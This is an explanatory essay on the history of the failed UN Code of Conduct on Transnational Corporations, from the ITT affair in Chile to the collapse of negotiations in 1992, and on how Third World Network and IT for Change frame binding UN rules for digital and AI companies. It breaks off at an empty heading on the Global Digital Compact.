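# The Failed UN Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations as a Precedent for Binding Rules on Big Tech and AI

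## What was the UN code of conduct, and what would it have required?

The United Nations Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations was a proposed set of international rules on how companies should behave in the countries where they operate and how those countries' governments should treat them. Governments began negotiating it in 1977 and gave up in 1992 without adopting it. Third World Network and IT for Change, two civil society organisations from the global South, now cite it when they call for binding UN obligations on digital and AI companies.

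A transnational corporation is a company that controls operations in two or more countries. Its home country is where the parent company is based, and the other countries where it operates are host countries. In the 1970s most of these companies came from a few rich countries, and developing countries were nearly always hosts. Sauvant (2014), in *The Negotiations of the United Nations Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations*, puts developing countries' share of the world's outward investment at about 2% in the first half of the 1980s. Sauvant gives an insider's account, having worked in the UN office that serviced the talks, but he also interviewed negotiators from several sides. He writes that UN documents first used "multinational" instead of "transnational", but delegates objected that citizens of a single country owned most of these firms. They also wanted to avoid confusion with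 the jointly owned "multinational" companies that the Andean states were planning.

### ITT in Chile

The UN took up the issue of transnational corporations because of an affair involving International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT), an American conglomerate that owned 70% of the Chile Telephone Company. In 1970 Salvador Allende, a Marxist, ran for president of Chile, promising to nationalise basic industries and bring services such as the telephones under Chilean ownership.

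According to *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975), a staff report of the US Senate's Church Committee, ITT offered the CIA $1 million to support Jorge Alessandri, Allende's conservative rival. The CIA refused the money but advised ITT on how to pass funds secretly, and at least $350,000 from the company went to the campaign against Allende. Other American companies gave roughly the same amount. After Allende came first in the September vote, a CIA official tried to draw ITT into a campaign of economic pressure on Chile. CIA documents record that the company took note but did not actively respond.

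Allende took office anyway, and on 4 December 1972 he brought his complaint to the UN General Assembly. In *Enough — no more dependence!* (Allende, 1972), he accused ITT of trying to provoke a civil war. He said he had with him the company's 18-point proposal to the US government, dated October 1971, for bringing him down within six months. More broadly, he charged that such companies answered to no parliament or other body representing the collective interest. The Chilean military overthrew him nine months later. Sauvant writes that ITT's interference eventually contributed to the coup, but that is harder to establish than the election money. The Church Committee found that Washington had tried to foment a coup in 1970, but found no evidence of direct US involvement in the 1973 coup.

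The speech drew much attention to the issue, but the UN had already started work on it. In July 1972, after an earlier complaint from Chile, the UN's Economic and Social Council had voted unanimously for a group of prominent figures to study these companies and recommend international action.

### From one scandal to a UN programme

One company's conduct in one country would probably not have produced a code by itself. By the early 1970s, most colonies had won independence and joined the UN. Nationalisations of foreign property were at their peak, and in 1973 the oil exporters had shown how much bargaining power raw-material producers could have as a group. Developing countries, supported by the socialist states, took the opportunity to demand a New International Economic Order, a programme for changing the rules of trade, finance and investment in their favour.

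The General Assembly adopted the programme's two founding texts on 1 May 1974. The declaration, Resolution 3201 (S-VI), listed among its principles the regulation and supervision of transnational corporations in the interest of the countries where they operate. The *Programme of Action on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order* (1974) called for an international code of conduct. Both passed without a vote, although some developed countries registered strong reservations. In December the Assembly voted on a third text, the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which also dealt with regulating these companies. Six developed countries opposed it and ten countries abstained.

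In August 1974, a resolution of the Economic and Social Council created the UN Centre on Transnational Corporations (UNCTC), a secretariat that opened on 1 November 1975. A second resolution, in December 1974, led to the Commission on Transnational Corporations, made up of government representatives. The Commission first met in March 1975 and made the code its highest priority. A year later it set up an intergovernmental working group to write the text, and that group first met in January 1977.

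The UNCTC had other work besides the code. The United Nations' *Proposed Medium-Term Plan for the Period 1992-1997* (1990) lists researching the effects of transnational corporations, collecting information on individual companies, and training and advising governments, especially those of developing countries, which had to deal with much better-informed companies. The UNCTC also ran joint units with the UN's five regional commissions. Sauvant stresses that the office was "on" transnational corporations, neither for nor against them, although he admits that many of its staff sympathised with the developing countries.

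### What the 1983 draft contained

The working group met 17 times and submitted its draft in 1982. By then, according to Sauvant's count, governments had fully agreed on two-thirds of its 71 provisions. The Commission settled a few more at a special session in the spring of 1983. The United Nations (1983) published the resulting text with its unresolved wording intact. It is the most advanced draft with formal status that governments negotiated together.

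Square brackets in the draft mark words that governments had not agreed on, and adjacent bracketed passages are rival versions. Under paragraph 15, the clause closest to the ITT affair, companies were not to "interfere [illegally] in the internal [political] affairs" of a host country. The word "illegally" would limit the ban to interference that the host country's law forbade; without it, any interference would be a breach. Allende's case had inspired this clause, but more than a decade after his speech, governments had still not agreed on it or on the related clause about interference between states, according to the United Nations' *Report on the Special Session* (1983).

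The code would have covered any enterprise with entities in two or more countries if those entities followed a common strategy and one could exercise significant influence over the others, "by ownership or otherwise". This definition was broad, since a company might have such influence through contracts alone. Western and socialist governments disagreed over whether to state that the definition included publicly owned companies, and this was the main difference between the rival versions.

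**Duties of companies.** Paragraphs 6 to 46, more than half the draft, set out what companies should do. They would respect the host country's sovereignty, obey its laws, work in line with its development policies, respect human rights and refrain from discrimination. If circumstances had changed fundamentally since a company signed a contract with a government, the company would cooperate in renegotiating the contract. Paragraph 14 had two versions. One would have had companies make no new investments in apartheid South Africa and leave Namibia at once. The other would only have had companies operating there work against racial discrimination.

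The economic paragraphs are more technical, and governments had agreed on most of them. Companies would train and promote local staff. They would respond to a host government's requests to spread withdrawals of profits or capital over a limited period, if withdrawing the money all at once would cause the country serious balance-of-payments difficulties. In sales between their own branches, they would use market prices, or the prices unrelated firms would have charged each other, so that they could not shift profits to wherever tax was lowest. They would tell the authorities, on request or at regular intervals, about their products' dangers to health and any bans or warnings imposed by other countries. The draft dealt with environmental hazards in nearly the same words. On labour and competition, it mostly referred to narrower codes that governments had negotiated in the same years.

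The disclosure provisions were the most detailed. Each company would have had to publish yearly accounts for the whole enterprise within twelve months of the end of its financial year. It would also have had to disclose its ownership structure, number of employees and policy on internal pricing, and break down sales and results by country or region as far as practicable. Trade unions would have received enough information to form a true view of their local employer's performance. Companies could have disclosed less, however, because the amount of detail could depend on confidentiality, cost and the effect on their competitive position.

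**Treatment by host governments.** Paragraphs 47 to 58 cover what companies could expect in return. Paragraph 47, which has no brackets, recognises the right of states to regulate the entry of transnational corporations and to keep them out of particular sectors. Most of the rest was in dispute: whether governments owed companies "fair and equitable" treatment under international law or only under their own laws, whether foreign firms should be treated as well as domestic ones, and whether they could freely send their earnings home.

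The draft contained four versions of its paragraph on nationalisation. Under all four, a state could nationalise foreign property but owed compensation. In the first, the state would pay "adequate" compensation, taking into account its own laws and whatever circumstances it deemed relevant, and its own courts would settle any dispute. In the second, it would pay "prompt, adequate and effective compensation" equal to the full market value of the business as a going concern, in freely convertible currency. The rival texts on jurisdiction were similarly divided between leaving disputes to the host country's courts and allowing the parties to take them to international arbitration.

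Under the code, governments would exchange information and consult each other when their laws made conflicting demands on the same company. Paragraph 64 said they would not use companies to intervene in other states' affairs. A bracketed addition would have had each government act within its own jurisdiction to stop companies from interfering abroad. Paragraph 65 said that a government taking up a company's case should first let the company exhaust the legal remedies of the host country, and should never use coercion contrary to the UN Charter.

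**Implementation.** Governments would publicise the code, report on it to the Commission and take its objectives into account when making laws. The Commission would assess progress every two years or so, mostly from governments' reports. Under another bracketed passage, the Commission could clarify what a provision meant in the light of an actual case, but it "shall not draw conclusions concerning the conduct of the parties involved". The draft contains no penalties and no procedure for a citizen or trade union to bring a complaint against a company.

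### The ITT case under the draft

Suppose governments had adopted this text before 1970. How much of ITT's conduct would it have covered?

The code might not have prohibited the campaign money. If "illegally" were struck from paragraph 15, secretly funding one side in an election would surely count as interference. If the word stayed, the answer would depend on what Chilean law at the time allowed foreign donors to do. Paragraph 16, on political activities, depended on local law and policy in much the same way. The draft's anti-corruption clause probably would not have covered the money either, because it concerned payments to public officials for how they performed their duties, not gifts to a candidate's campaign.

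The 18-point plan is an easier case. Paragraph 18, where the only bracketed text was the choice between "should" and "shall", said companies were not to ask their governments to use unlawful coercion on their behalf. That clearly covers a request that Washington strangle Chile's economy and bring down its government. The US government's own conduct would have conflicted with paragraph 64, since recruiting American businesses to put economic pressure on Chile looks very much like using them as instruments of intervention.

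The host government would have had obligations too. By Allende's account, ITT turned down a price for the telephone company based on the verdict of international experts, and he then sent Congress a bill to nationalise it. Time's *ITT's Big Conglomerate of Troubles* described it as a $222 million company and reported that Allende had not mentioned compensation. If that figure was a fair market value, ITT's 70% was worth about $155 million, and under the second version of the nationalisation clause Chile would have owed that sum promptly and in convertible currency. Under the first version it might have owed far less. When Chile nationalised its copper mines, it had deducted all profits above 12% a year since 1955 from the compensation, and the first version would not have stopped it from making a similar deduction for the telephone company. The chairmen of the 1983 session proposed a compromise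 in which compensation followed "the applicable legal rules", but it did not specify whose rules applied, so each side could have signed it and still believed that its own version had prevailed.

Chile could then have taken its complaint about ITT to the Commission, which would have helped the two governments consult if both agreed. The Commission might have explained what paragraph 15 meant, but it could not have found that ITT had broken it.

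### Binding or voluntary?

A binding instrument, usually a treaty, legally obliges the states that accept it to apply its rules to companies through their own law. A voluntary instrument recommends conduct, and nobody can be punished for ignoring it, though it may still have some effect through publicity, regular review or later national legislation. The record is mixed on whether the UN code was meant to be binding, although people often remember it that way.

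The code was first conceived as voluntary. The group of prominent figures that the Economic and Social Council had asked for in 1972 reported in 1974, and envisioned "a set of recommendations" addressed to both governments and companies. According to Sauvant, developing countries wanted binding rules for companies but resisted binding rules on their own treatment of investors. Developed countries were ready to accept guidelines for their firms as long as these stayed voluntary, and cared most about strong protection for investments abroad. Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, said in August 1975 that his government would make a major effort to agree on basic principles, but that a treaty with binding rules for multinational enterprises did not seem possible in the near future.

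The drafters put off deciding whether the rules for companies would be recommendations or obligations. They wrote "should/shall" into nearly every paragraph on company conduct, with "should" marking a recommendation and "shall" an obligation. Even the paragraphs that counted as agreed, such as the one on human rights, left this choice open. Most of the paragraphs on how host governments should treat companies use only "should", which fits what the developing countries wanted, though the draft's wording is too uneven for this to prove much.

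As the talks went on, participants increasingly expected a voluntary code. In 1980 the Economic and Social Council called for a code that was "effective, comprehensive, widely accepted, and universally adopted", which left open whether it would be binding. A footnote to the 1983 draft lists the code's legal nature as unsettled. Two years later the Commission's expert advisers, who came from business, trade unions, non-governmental organisations and universities, wrote compromise texts on the main disputed points by assuming that the code would be non-mandatory. Sauvant, relying on interviews with the working group's secretary and a Swiss negotiator, says that participants tacitly expected this outcome, although governments never formally decided it. Developing countries therefore demanded a binding code, but governments never agreed on a binding text.

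Sauvant reports that some people in the United States feared that even a voluntary code could be cited against companies in American courts.

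## Why was the code abandoned?

When the talks began, each group of countries had something to gain from a code, but in different halves of it. By 1992, some governments had got what they wanted by other means, and others no longer wanted what they had originally sought.

### What each bloc wanted

Developing countries had almost no investors abroad to protect. Their companies invested little more than $1 billion a year in other countries in the early 1980s, so their governments wanted the code to regulate foreign companies without placing obligations on host countries. Many of these countries had only recently become independent and intended to decide for themselves which investors to admit and on what terms.

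Developed countries already had rules for investment among themselves, mostly from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of rich countries, and they trusted each other's courts. They worried about developing countries, where governments were nationalising property and judges were not always independent, so they mainly wanted a code of conduct for host governments. They had a weaker interest in guidelines for companies, because trade unions feared that employers would move jobs abroad and because a code with worldwide support would have reduced criticism of Western firms.

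The socialist countries neither received nor made much foreign investment. Klaus Sahlgren, the UNCTC's first director, summed up their view of transnational corporations as "poisonous flowers on the dungheap of a dying capitalism". They supported the developing countries, partly to embarrass the West, and insisted that the code should not cover their own state firms. But Sauvant quotes Guttorm Vik, a Norwegian negotiator, who recalled that the alliance "annoyed the hell out of the developed countries" and hardened the sceptics among them.

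The obvious deal was for developing countries to get rules for companies in return for accepting rules for host governments. But the negotiators started with the company rules and had drafted most of them by 1981, so developing countries could expect little from the remaining talks except having to make concessions. Meanwhile, developed countries were satisfying their trade unions outside the code talks. The OECD adopted voluntary guidelines for multinational companies in 1976, and the International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted a declaration on their labour practices in 1977. Each took less than eighteen months to negotiate. Kari Tapiola, a trade union official who took part in the code talks, later called the OECD guidelines a "pre-emptive strike".

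### The disputed clauses

Sten Niklasson, the Swedish chairman of the working group, counted only "five or six hard core difficulties" when he handed over the draft in 1982. Most concerned whether the host country's law or international law would prevail.

Developed countries wanted the code to confirm that international law set a minimum standard for the treatment of foreign investors, whatever local law provided. Developing countries replied that they had taken no part in making that law. Latin American governments held to the Calvo doctrine, under which a foreign investor gets the same treatment as a local one and takes any dispute to the local courts. One proposed compromise would have required states to honour their "international obligations" without mentioning "international law". Most governments on both sides could apparently have accepted this, but some in the United States saw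 a real difference, because a state can choose which obligations to take on. Seymour Rubin, the first US representative on the Commission, thought the distinction "neither clear nor vital" (Collins 1990, *Codifying Corporate Accountability*), but governments never settled the issue.

The negotiators also failed to agree on how far to qualify national treatment, the rule that a host country treats foreign firms at least as well as its own. Marino Baldi, who chaired the Western group, thought a compromise quite possible. But the United Nations' *International framework for transnational corporations* (1992) still listed the question as open and suggested that developing countries might need broad exceptions until they had narrowed the economic gap with rich ones. The negotiators did reach an understanding on the vaguer promise of "fair and equitable" treatment.

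The United Nations' *Progress made in the work on the code of conduct* (1991) records that in informal talks in early 1990 the negotiators agreed on a standard of compensation for nationalised property, but only on condition that they also found a satisfactory way to refer to international law. They never found one, and by 1992 compensation was unresolved again. By then the question mattered much less in practice. Peter Hansen, the UNCTC's last director, pointed out that governments in developing countries had expropriated foreign investments 83 times in 1975 and only once in 1985. A more pressing question was who would judge disputes between companies and host governments. The text left this to national authorities, while the United States wanted a binding international procedure.

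The same informal talks did settle the clause on interference in a host country's internal affairs, more than seventeen years after Allende's speech.

It is less clear whether governments settled the dispute over counting socialist firms as transnational corporations. Collins reports that they agreed to cover all enterprises, whether private, public or mixed. Sauvant writes that they never formally resolved the issue, though the socialist countries had shown signs of giving way. Both accounts can be right, because no provision was final until governments had agreed on the whole code. The dispute did damage in the meantime. In 1987 Juliana Pilon of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, called the possible exemption for socialist firms the principal reason Washington had distanced itself from the UNCTC. But Washington did not become more supportive of the code once the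 socialist countries gave way, so the exemption was probably not its main objection.

The two sides also disagreed about enforcement. Each wanted strong supervision of the other's duties but weak supervision of its own. Developed countries feared that even a modest review procedure would eventually turn the Commission into a tribunal that judged their companies.

### The end of the talks, 1990–1993

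The negotiators made no formal progress after 1983. Niklasson had overcome several earlier disputes by inviting key delegates to a remote Swedish castle and keeping them there until they compromised, but later meetings were less productive. In October 1986 a round table of policy makers and negotiators in Montreux concluded that the remaining differences were small compared with the benefits of a code (Raghavan 1986, *United Nations*), but the negotiators did not resolve them.

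In January 1990 the officers of the Commission's special session considered whether to suspend the talks, send the existing text up for adoption, or finish quickly. They chose to finish by July, on the understanding that only minor changes were needed. Three days later the Western group submitted a list of provisions it wanted to refine. The list covered nearly all the hard issues, including international law, compensation, national treatment and dispute settlement. According to Collins, the American delegation raised further objections in April.

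Miguel Marin-Bosch, the Mexican chairman, then tried to meet the objections by asking the Western delegations in May what wording they could accept on the outstanding points. He added their language to his own draft, especially the British and American suggestions, and circulated it. The United States and Britain still refused. He was told that the draft "did not smell right". He never found out whether the developing countries would have accepted it, because there seemed little point in asking them after the two Western governments had refused.

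Marin-Bosch sent the text to the Economic and Social Council, which passed it to the General Assembly. On 21 December 1990 the Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution calling for intensive consultations aimed at an early agreement (United Nations, 1991). The United States therefore let the resolution through, but in March 1991 it instructed its embassies to lobby for an end to the negotiations, calling the code "a relic of another era". It told embassy staff to approach the officials responsible for investment rather than those who dealt with the UN. A round of consultations that September produced no agreement.

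In 1992, the UN abolished the UNCTC and gave its work to a division of another department. Then, from 21 to 23 July, Farooq Sobhan of Bangladesh chaired the last consultations on the code. Delegations concluded that "no consensus was possible on the draft code at present", according to the United Nations' *Report of the Economic and Social Council* (1992). They cited the changed economic environment and the importance of encouraging foreign investment, and proposed a fresh approach, possibly guidelines on foreign investment. Sobhan later told Sauvant that neither developed nor developing countries were interested in continuing.

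In April 1993 the Commission asked the Economic and Social Council to take note of the failed consultations. The Council did so on 29 July, which formally ended the negotiations. Accounts differ on when the negotiations ended because some use the date of the July 1992 consultations and others use the date of the Council's resolution. Also in 1993, the UNCTC's former staff moved to Geneva to join the UN Conference on Trade and Development.

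### Home governments and business

The best-documented cause is opposition from home governments, above all the United States. It was not there from the start. In the late 1970s the US, British and West German governments all had ties to trade unions, and Henry Kissinger had supported agreed principles even before that. Margaret Thatcher, elected in 1979, and Ronald Reagan, elected in 1980, saw guidelines for companies as interference in the market. By early 1984 the Reagan administration was fighting the UN over both this code and consumer protection guidelines, according to Multinational Monitor (1984). The General Assembly still adopted the consumer guidelines in April 1985, so US opposition was not always enough to block UN guidelines.

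The code's origins made it more vulnerable. Conservatives in Washington and London associated it with the New International Economic Order, which they wanted to defeat. This helps explain why they rejected a text that contained so much of their own wording. Because the negotiators wanted to adopt the code by consensus, the large home countries could block it by withholding their agreement. The developing countries could have forced a vote and probably won it, but the code would have meant little if the countries where most of the companies were based had rejected it.

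There is some evidence that business lobbying lay behind the governments' position. Dao and Hammouri (2026), in *Launching the Archive of the UN Centre for Transnational Corporations*, describe "fierce opposition from business, liberal economists, and Western mainstream media", but they do not document it. Collins reports that in November 1989 David Gill, chairman of an American business council, told Congress that the Commission should leave the legal principles on foreign investment to the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and an agency that insures investors. This would have suited business, because rich countries have most of the votes at the Bank and the Fund. The Heritage Foundation's *The Centre on Transnational Corporations* quoted the economist Murray Weidenbaum, who warned that voluntary guidelines later become the basis for treaties.

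Some people in business, however, supported the code. Sidney Willner, a former vice chairman of Hilton International, said that his staff abroad had often asked to bend the company's principles because competitors had none, and that a common standard would help. Collins admits that few executives agreed with him, and as a consultant to an international consumer federation that supported the code, she had no reason to play down business hostility. Supporters also lobbied. Esther Peterson, who represented the same federation at the UN, arranged several congressional hearings on the code between 1987 and 1990. The evidence shows that business representatives argued publicly against the code, but there is much less evidence that they changed any government's mind, and the Reagan administration needed little persuading.

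### Debt and investment treaties

Developing countries gave up on the code for their own reasons, not because of American opposition. A major reason was the debt crisis, which began in Mexico in 1982. Commercial banks stopped lending, and governments short of capital turned to foreign investment, which they did not have to repay like a loan. The UN acknowledged in its February 1992 report that these shortages had made developing countries' earlier objections to investors' terms less important. Developing countries also changed course because several East Asian economies had grown quickly with the help of foreign companies, and because the collapse of the socialist states had discredited central planning as an alternative.

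The change showed in the treaties governments signed. Latin American countries had been the firmest defenders of the Calvo doctrine, but Bolivia accepted international arbitration in an investment treaty with West Germany in 1987. Argentina did the same in 1990, and Chile, Allende's country, followed in 1991. The Andean countries also abolished their joint restrictions on foreign investors.

Developing countries were now accepting, one treaty at a time, the protections they had resisted in the negotiations. This narrowed the gap between the blocs, but it also left developed countries with no need for a code. A bilateral investment treaty gave their companies binding protection, and increasingly the right to take a host government to international arbitration, while placing no duties on the companies. The code would have offered weaker protection, probably in voluntary form, along with guidelines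 for companies, so the treaties were clearly better for a home government that cared mainly about its investors.

Sauvant counts 131 such treaties by 1980 and 371 by the end of the decade, although the 371 includes only those still in force in 2013. Writing in 1993, Kline put the total at over 400 in *International regulation of transnational business*. About 1,500 new treaties followed in the 1990s. The treaties therefore cannot explain why the talks stalled in 1983, when there were still relatively few and the United States had barely begun its own programme. They better explain why developed countries felt able to abandon the talks in 1990.

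The talks had also lost urgency. Kline told Congress in November 1989 that governments might call them off for lack of political interest, largely because the worst crises had passed. Governments had largely stopped nationalising companies, and there had been no new scandal on the scale of ITT's in Chile.

### Was the code too ambitious?

Another explanation is that the text tried to do too much. It covered subjects ranging from bribery to balance-of-payments problems, and governments had never negotiated a comprehensive investment agreement that also covered companies' conduct. Niklasson recalled that many delegations arrived with "the faintest idea of the practical issues", and thought 12 to 15 months of preparation would have fixed this. The OECD and ILO texts, which were narrower or involved fewer countries, were adopted quickly.

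Narrower texts failed too. From 1976 to 1985, governments negotiated a separate code on the transfer of technology but never completed it. A draft agreement on illicit payments, which the United States itself had proposed, reached the General Assembly in 1979 and got no further. A broad agenda also gives each side more to trade. The code's breadth probably slowed the talks, and the delay hurt its chances, but only a few clauses remained in dispute at the end, and governments had understood those well for years.

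Sauvant attributes the code's failure mainly to timing. He thinks that if governments ever had a chance to adopt a balanced, voluntary code, it was between the late 1970s and about 1982, before economic and political changes in the world ended it. Sauvant is a former UNCTC official who testified to Congress about the code as late as May 1992, so he has some reason to blame circumstances rather than the text or the secretariat. But his account fits the sequence of events, and Sobhan's verdict on the 1992 consultations supports it.

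Sauvant concludes from the experience that governments should prepare thoroughly, prefer instruments on specific issues to comprehensive ones, and act while public pressure lasts. He also argues that a voluntary text can gain force over time if outsiders can bring complaints under it. Trade unions brought 19 of the first 30 cases under the OECD guidelines. After a review in 2000 opened the national complaints offices to any interested party, unions and other non-governmental organisations filed nearly all of some 300 cases by the end of 2013. The guidelines still carry no penalties, and by his own account they seemed moribund in the 1990s, so their improvement was not automatic. *Looking Back, Looking Ahead* (2016), a version of these lessons from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, applied them to the proposed business and human rights treaty.

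### Ruggie's cautionary tale

John Ruggie drew up the UN Guiding Principles, the voluntary standards on business and human rights that the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. According to Dao and Hammouri, he recalled the code as an example of the inevitable failure of more radical attempts to regulate companies internationally. They object that, on this view, the most anyone can hope for is to relieve some of the suffering companies cause while leaving their power in place. In 2026 they launched an archive of the UNCTC's papers, which they present as a resource for current campaigns and not as a story of inevitable failure or heroic victory.

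It is hard to call the code's failure "inevitable" when governments had agreed on two-thirds of its provisions by 1982. Radicalism does not explain the final rejection either. Dao and Hammouri point out that successive revisions had made the code steadily friendlier to investors, and Marin-Bosch's experience in 1990 supports their point. But that episode also gives some support to Ruggie's pessimism. If the main home governments would not accept a mild and probably voluntary code that they had partly written themselves, they would have been even less likely to accept a binding one.

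Contributors to the symposium that accompanies the archive also disagree about how radical the UNCTC was. Kalika Mehta traces a retreat in its reports between 1982 and 1985, from talk of dependency and structural change to neutral, technical language. River Baars argues that the UNCTC took corporate capitalism for granted from the beginning. Wanshu Cong examines a 1982 UNCTC paper on cross-border data flows, which the code's modern advocates care about a great deal, and finds that UNCTC staff had already noticed an imbalance between North and South.

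## How do Third World Network and IT for Change use this history in their demands on digital and AI companies?

Neither organisation makes much use of the code's history. Third World Network's magazines have published at least three articles about the UN's failed attempts to regulate companies, but outside writers wrote all three, and only the earliest names the code. IT for Change has asked for binding UN rules on digital companies since at least 2017, but it relies on other history. Its 2017 draft treaty articles, its 2022 paper on multinational companies and its 2023 proposals for the Global Digital Compact do not mention the code. Even so, many of its demands resemble provisions of the code.

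### The two organisations and their coalition

Third World Network (TWN) is a non-profit research and advocacy organisation in Penang, Malaysia, with an office in Geneva. It campaigns on trade, development and the environment from the perspective of developing countries, and its magazines include *Third World Resurgence* and *Third World Economics*. *Companies behaving badly* (2025), an issue of *Third World Resurgence* about the proposed business and human rights treaty, carries a notice that its articles do not necessarily reflect TWN's positions. An article in these magazines is therefore weak evidence of TWN's views unless a TWN staff member wrote it.

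IT for Change, based in Bengaluru, India, works on digital technology and social justice. Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami write many of its policy papers. It has often worked through the Just Net Coalition, a network of civil society groups concerned with internet governance.

Third World Network and IT for Change both belong to the Global Digital Justice Forum, which brings together development organisations, trade unions, feminist groups, digital rights networks and corporate watchdogs. The forum's *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact* names 15 members, including Oxfam International and the Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy institute in Amsterdam. Members often publish each other's work, so several texts making the same argument may come from one small circle.

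### The code as a warning

In March 2015, nine months after the Human Rights Council voted to start work on a treaty, *Third World Resurgence* reprinted *How multinational companies keep avoiding the threat of regulation* from the news site The Conversation. Gonzalez Correa, who wrote it, was a sociologist at a British university and had no stated link to TWN. The article describes the code as the UN's first attempt to regulate multinational companies and says that it was never completed because developed and developing countries disagreed. The second attempt was a set of draft norms on companies' human rights responsibilities, but in 2004 the UN Commission on Human Rights said it had never asked for them and that they had no legal standing. The UN then turned to the voluntary Guiding Principles, which business received fairly warmly.

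Gonzalez Correa thinks a treaty could be useful, because companies can back out of voluntary commitments while risking little more than their reputation. But it would need the support of the countries where most of the companies are based, and the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan all voted against starting the talks. Gonzalez Correa predicts "the same story we have witnessed for 40 years", in which business opposes binding rules and governments are too close to business to make them. This is the only one of the three articles that names the code, and it uses the code to explain doubts about the treaty that TWN supports.

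Brennan and Berrón of the Transnational Institute are more hopeful in *A David and Goliath struggle for the 21st century*, which TWN reprinted in 2019. They open with Allende's 1972 speech and write that the UNCTC tried to make companies accountable for human rights until the UN closed it in 1993 "at the insistence of the US". In their account, the UN then settled for voluntary schemes, first the Global Compact, which Secretary-General Kofi Annan launched with companies in 1999, and later the Guiding Principles. They conclude that voluntary rules have failed and that governments should try binding ones again, this time with an organised international movement behind them.

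Their account of this history is imprecise. The UN abolished the UNCTC in 1992, not 1993, and human rights took up very little of the draft code. They cite no source for their claim of American insistence, although it would fit with the US campaign against the code the year before. They also don't mention the code itself.

*Third World Economics* (2020) reprinted a second essay by Brennan and Berrón, *Touching a nerve*. On the UN code's history, it says only that decades of attempts to regulate transnational corporations had been defeated by 2012. It also mentions a separate compulsory code of conduct, which an unofficial "people's tribunal" asked the Human Rights Council to write in 2010. Brennan and Berrón report that John Ruggie, who had used the UN code as a cautionary tale against binding rules, later criticised the European Union's stance on the treaty at a Finnish government conference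 and called a binding treaty "inevitable and desirable". If they report him correctly, he no longer thought that the code's failure ruled one out.

TWN's own staff make the case for the treaty without going back so far. *Ten years since launching negotiations on a business and human rights treaty*, a 2025 article by Mohamadieh, a legal adviser in TWN's Geneva office, draws its lessons from the ten years of treaty talks and from recent national laws and court cases. In the same issue of Third World Resurgence, four campaigners who want to exclude business lobbyists from the talks do cite an older precedent, but it is the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, which requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry.

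IT for Change (2022) had an even more obvious occasion to bring up the code but does not mention it. The paper discusses the OECD's 1976 guidelines for multinational companies, which the UN code was meant to rival. It also notes that talks on the human rights treaty had reached an impasse and complains that the UN has no binding rules for the digital economy.

IT for Change instead uses the history of internet governance. *Global Digital Compact*, a 2023 essay by Gurumurthy and Chami, goes back to the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Tunis in 2005. Developing countries wanted governments to settle internet policy together. The summit deferred this as "enhanced cooperation", and Gurumurthy and Chami write that the United States and its technology companies then blocked it. Two working groups ended without a result, and the Internet Governance Forum, meant as an interim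 step, became a "talk shop".

This closely resembles the history of the code. In both cases, developing countries asked for rules made by governments, the main home country resisted, and they ended up with something voluntary. Gurumurthy and Chami do not make the comparison. They have little need to, because the Tunis summit is more recent and involved some of the same companies they now want to regulate.

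### The code as a model

None of these texts presents the code or the UNCTC as a model. *Transnational Corporations at the Dawn of the Information Society* (Cong, 2026), from outside the two organisations, comes closer by connecting the UNCTC's work on cross-border data flows with current disputes over data between North and South.

Gurumurthy and Chami want a new UN agency for frontier technologies, modelled on the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards. They would have the agency plan work programmes and coordinate other UN bodies. They do not ask for an office to collect information on individual companies and help governments negotiate with them, as the UNCTC did, although this seems useful to a small country dealing with Google or OpenAI.

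The code's content probably makes it unattractive as a model for campaigners who want binding duties on companies. In its last years, most negotiators expected it to be voluntary, and it would have protected investors as well as setting standards for them.

### The 2017 draft articles

IT for Change made its most detailed demands in 2017, when it helped the Just Net Coalition draft articles on digital companies for the proposed business and human rights treaty. IT for Change's *Draft input text for UN treaty on TNCs and human rights* starts from the problem that a company can run a digital service from anywhere, so governments in the countries where people use it often cannot make the company respect human rights.

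Most of the articles place duties directly on companies. A company with a "substantial digital presence" in a country would register there, audit its systems for compliance with local law and report the results to a regulator. Free services would count as commercial activity if the company took users' data in exchange. The company would disclose how much data it collected in the country, what kind, and how it used the data. It would give users there at least as much privacy as it gives users in its home country. A large ride-hailing or accommodation platform would follow the regulations of that industry even if it called itself a technology provider. In many cases it would also have to treat its workers as employees.

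One article would require companies to ensure that their algorithms, including AI, do not make decisions that break national law, especially on human rights and discrimination. Companies would have to record the basis of automated decisions and show the records to regulators and to people who want to challenge a decision in court. Another article would make the company and its officials legally responsible for all actions from digital activities "under their control", whether or not a machine made the decision, subject to separate rules on the liability of intermediaries. A bank that used its own software to reject loan applicants because of their caste would clearly be responsible. It is less clear who would be responsible if the bank had bought access to another company's model, because the article does not specify which of them would control the activity.

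Governments would have duties too. A home government would make sure its companies met host countries' legitimate requests for data. States would also promise not to use digital companies to do things abroad that international law forbids states to do themselves.

National regulators and courts would do most of the enforcement, with help from companies' home governments. The articles create no international court or inspectorate. The Global Campaign, a larger alliance of social movements, proposed a treaty in the same year that did include an international tribunal, according to Brennan and Berrón. The text of the articles is also unfinished, and the article on tax ends with two question marks.

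Although IT for Change does not point it out, these articles have a lot in common with the 1983 draft of the code. Both require companies to obey the host country's laws and disclose information about their business there, and the articles' ban on using companies as instruments abroad is close to the code's paragraph 64. Both also have the weakness of depending on host governments to use their powers well. The 2017 articles would make companies hand over any data that officials "legitimately" required. The articles do refer to international norms and judicial oversight, but in a country without independent courts this duty could harm the people whose rights the treaty is supposed to protect.

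Richard Hill presented the coalition's case to the UN working group on the treaty on 24 October 2017. ALAI's *We need binding international rules for digital TNCs* (2017) reproduces his speech. He called it shocking that under the Guiding Principles companies "should" respect human rights and comply with the law, because in his view they must. The code's drafters had also been unable to agree on the word "should", even in the UN draft's paragraph on obeying local laws.

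Hill also accused the European Union of inconsistency. In Geneva, the EU argued that no new binding rules on companies and human rights were needed, while at the World Trade Organization it proposed binding rules to protect the free flow of data. Hill did not mention that home governments had made much the same choice when they preferred investment treaties to the code.

### The Global Digital Compact

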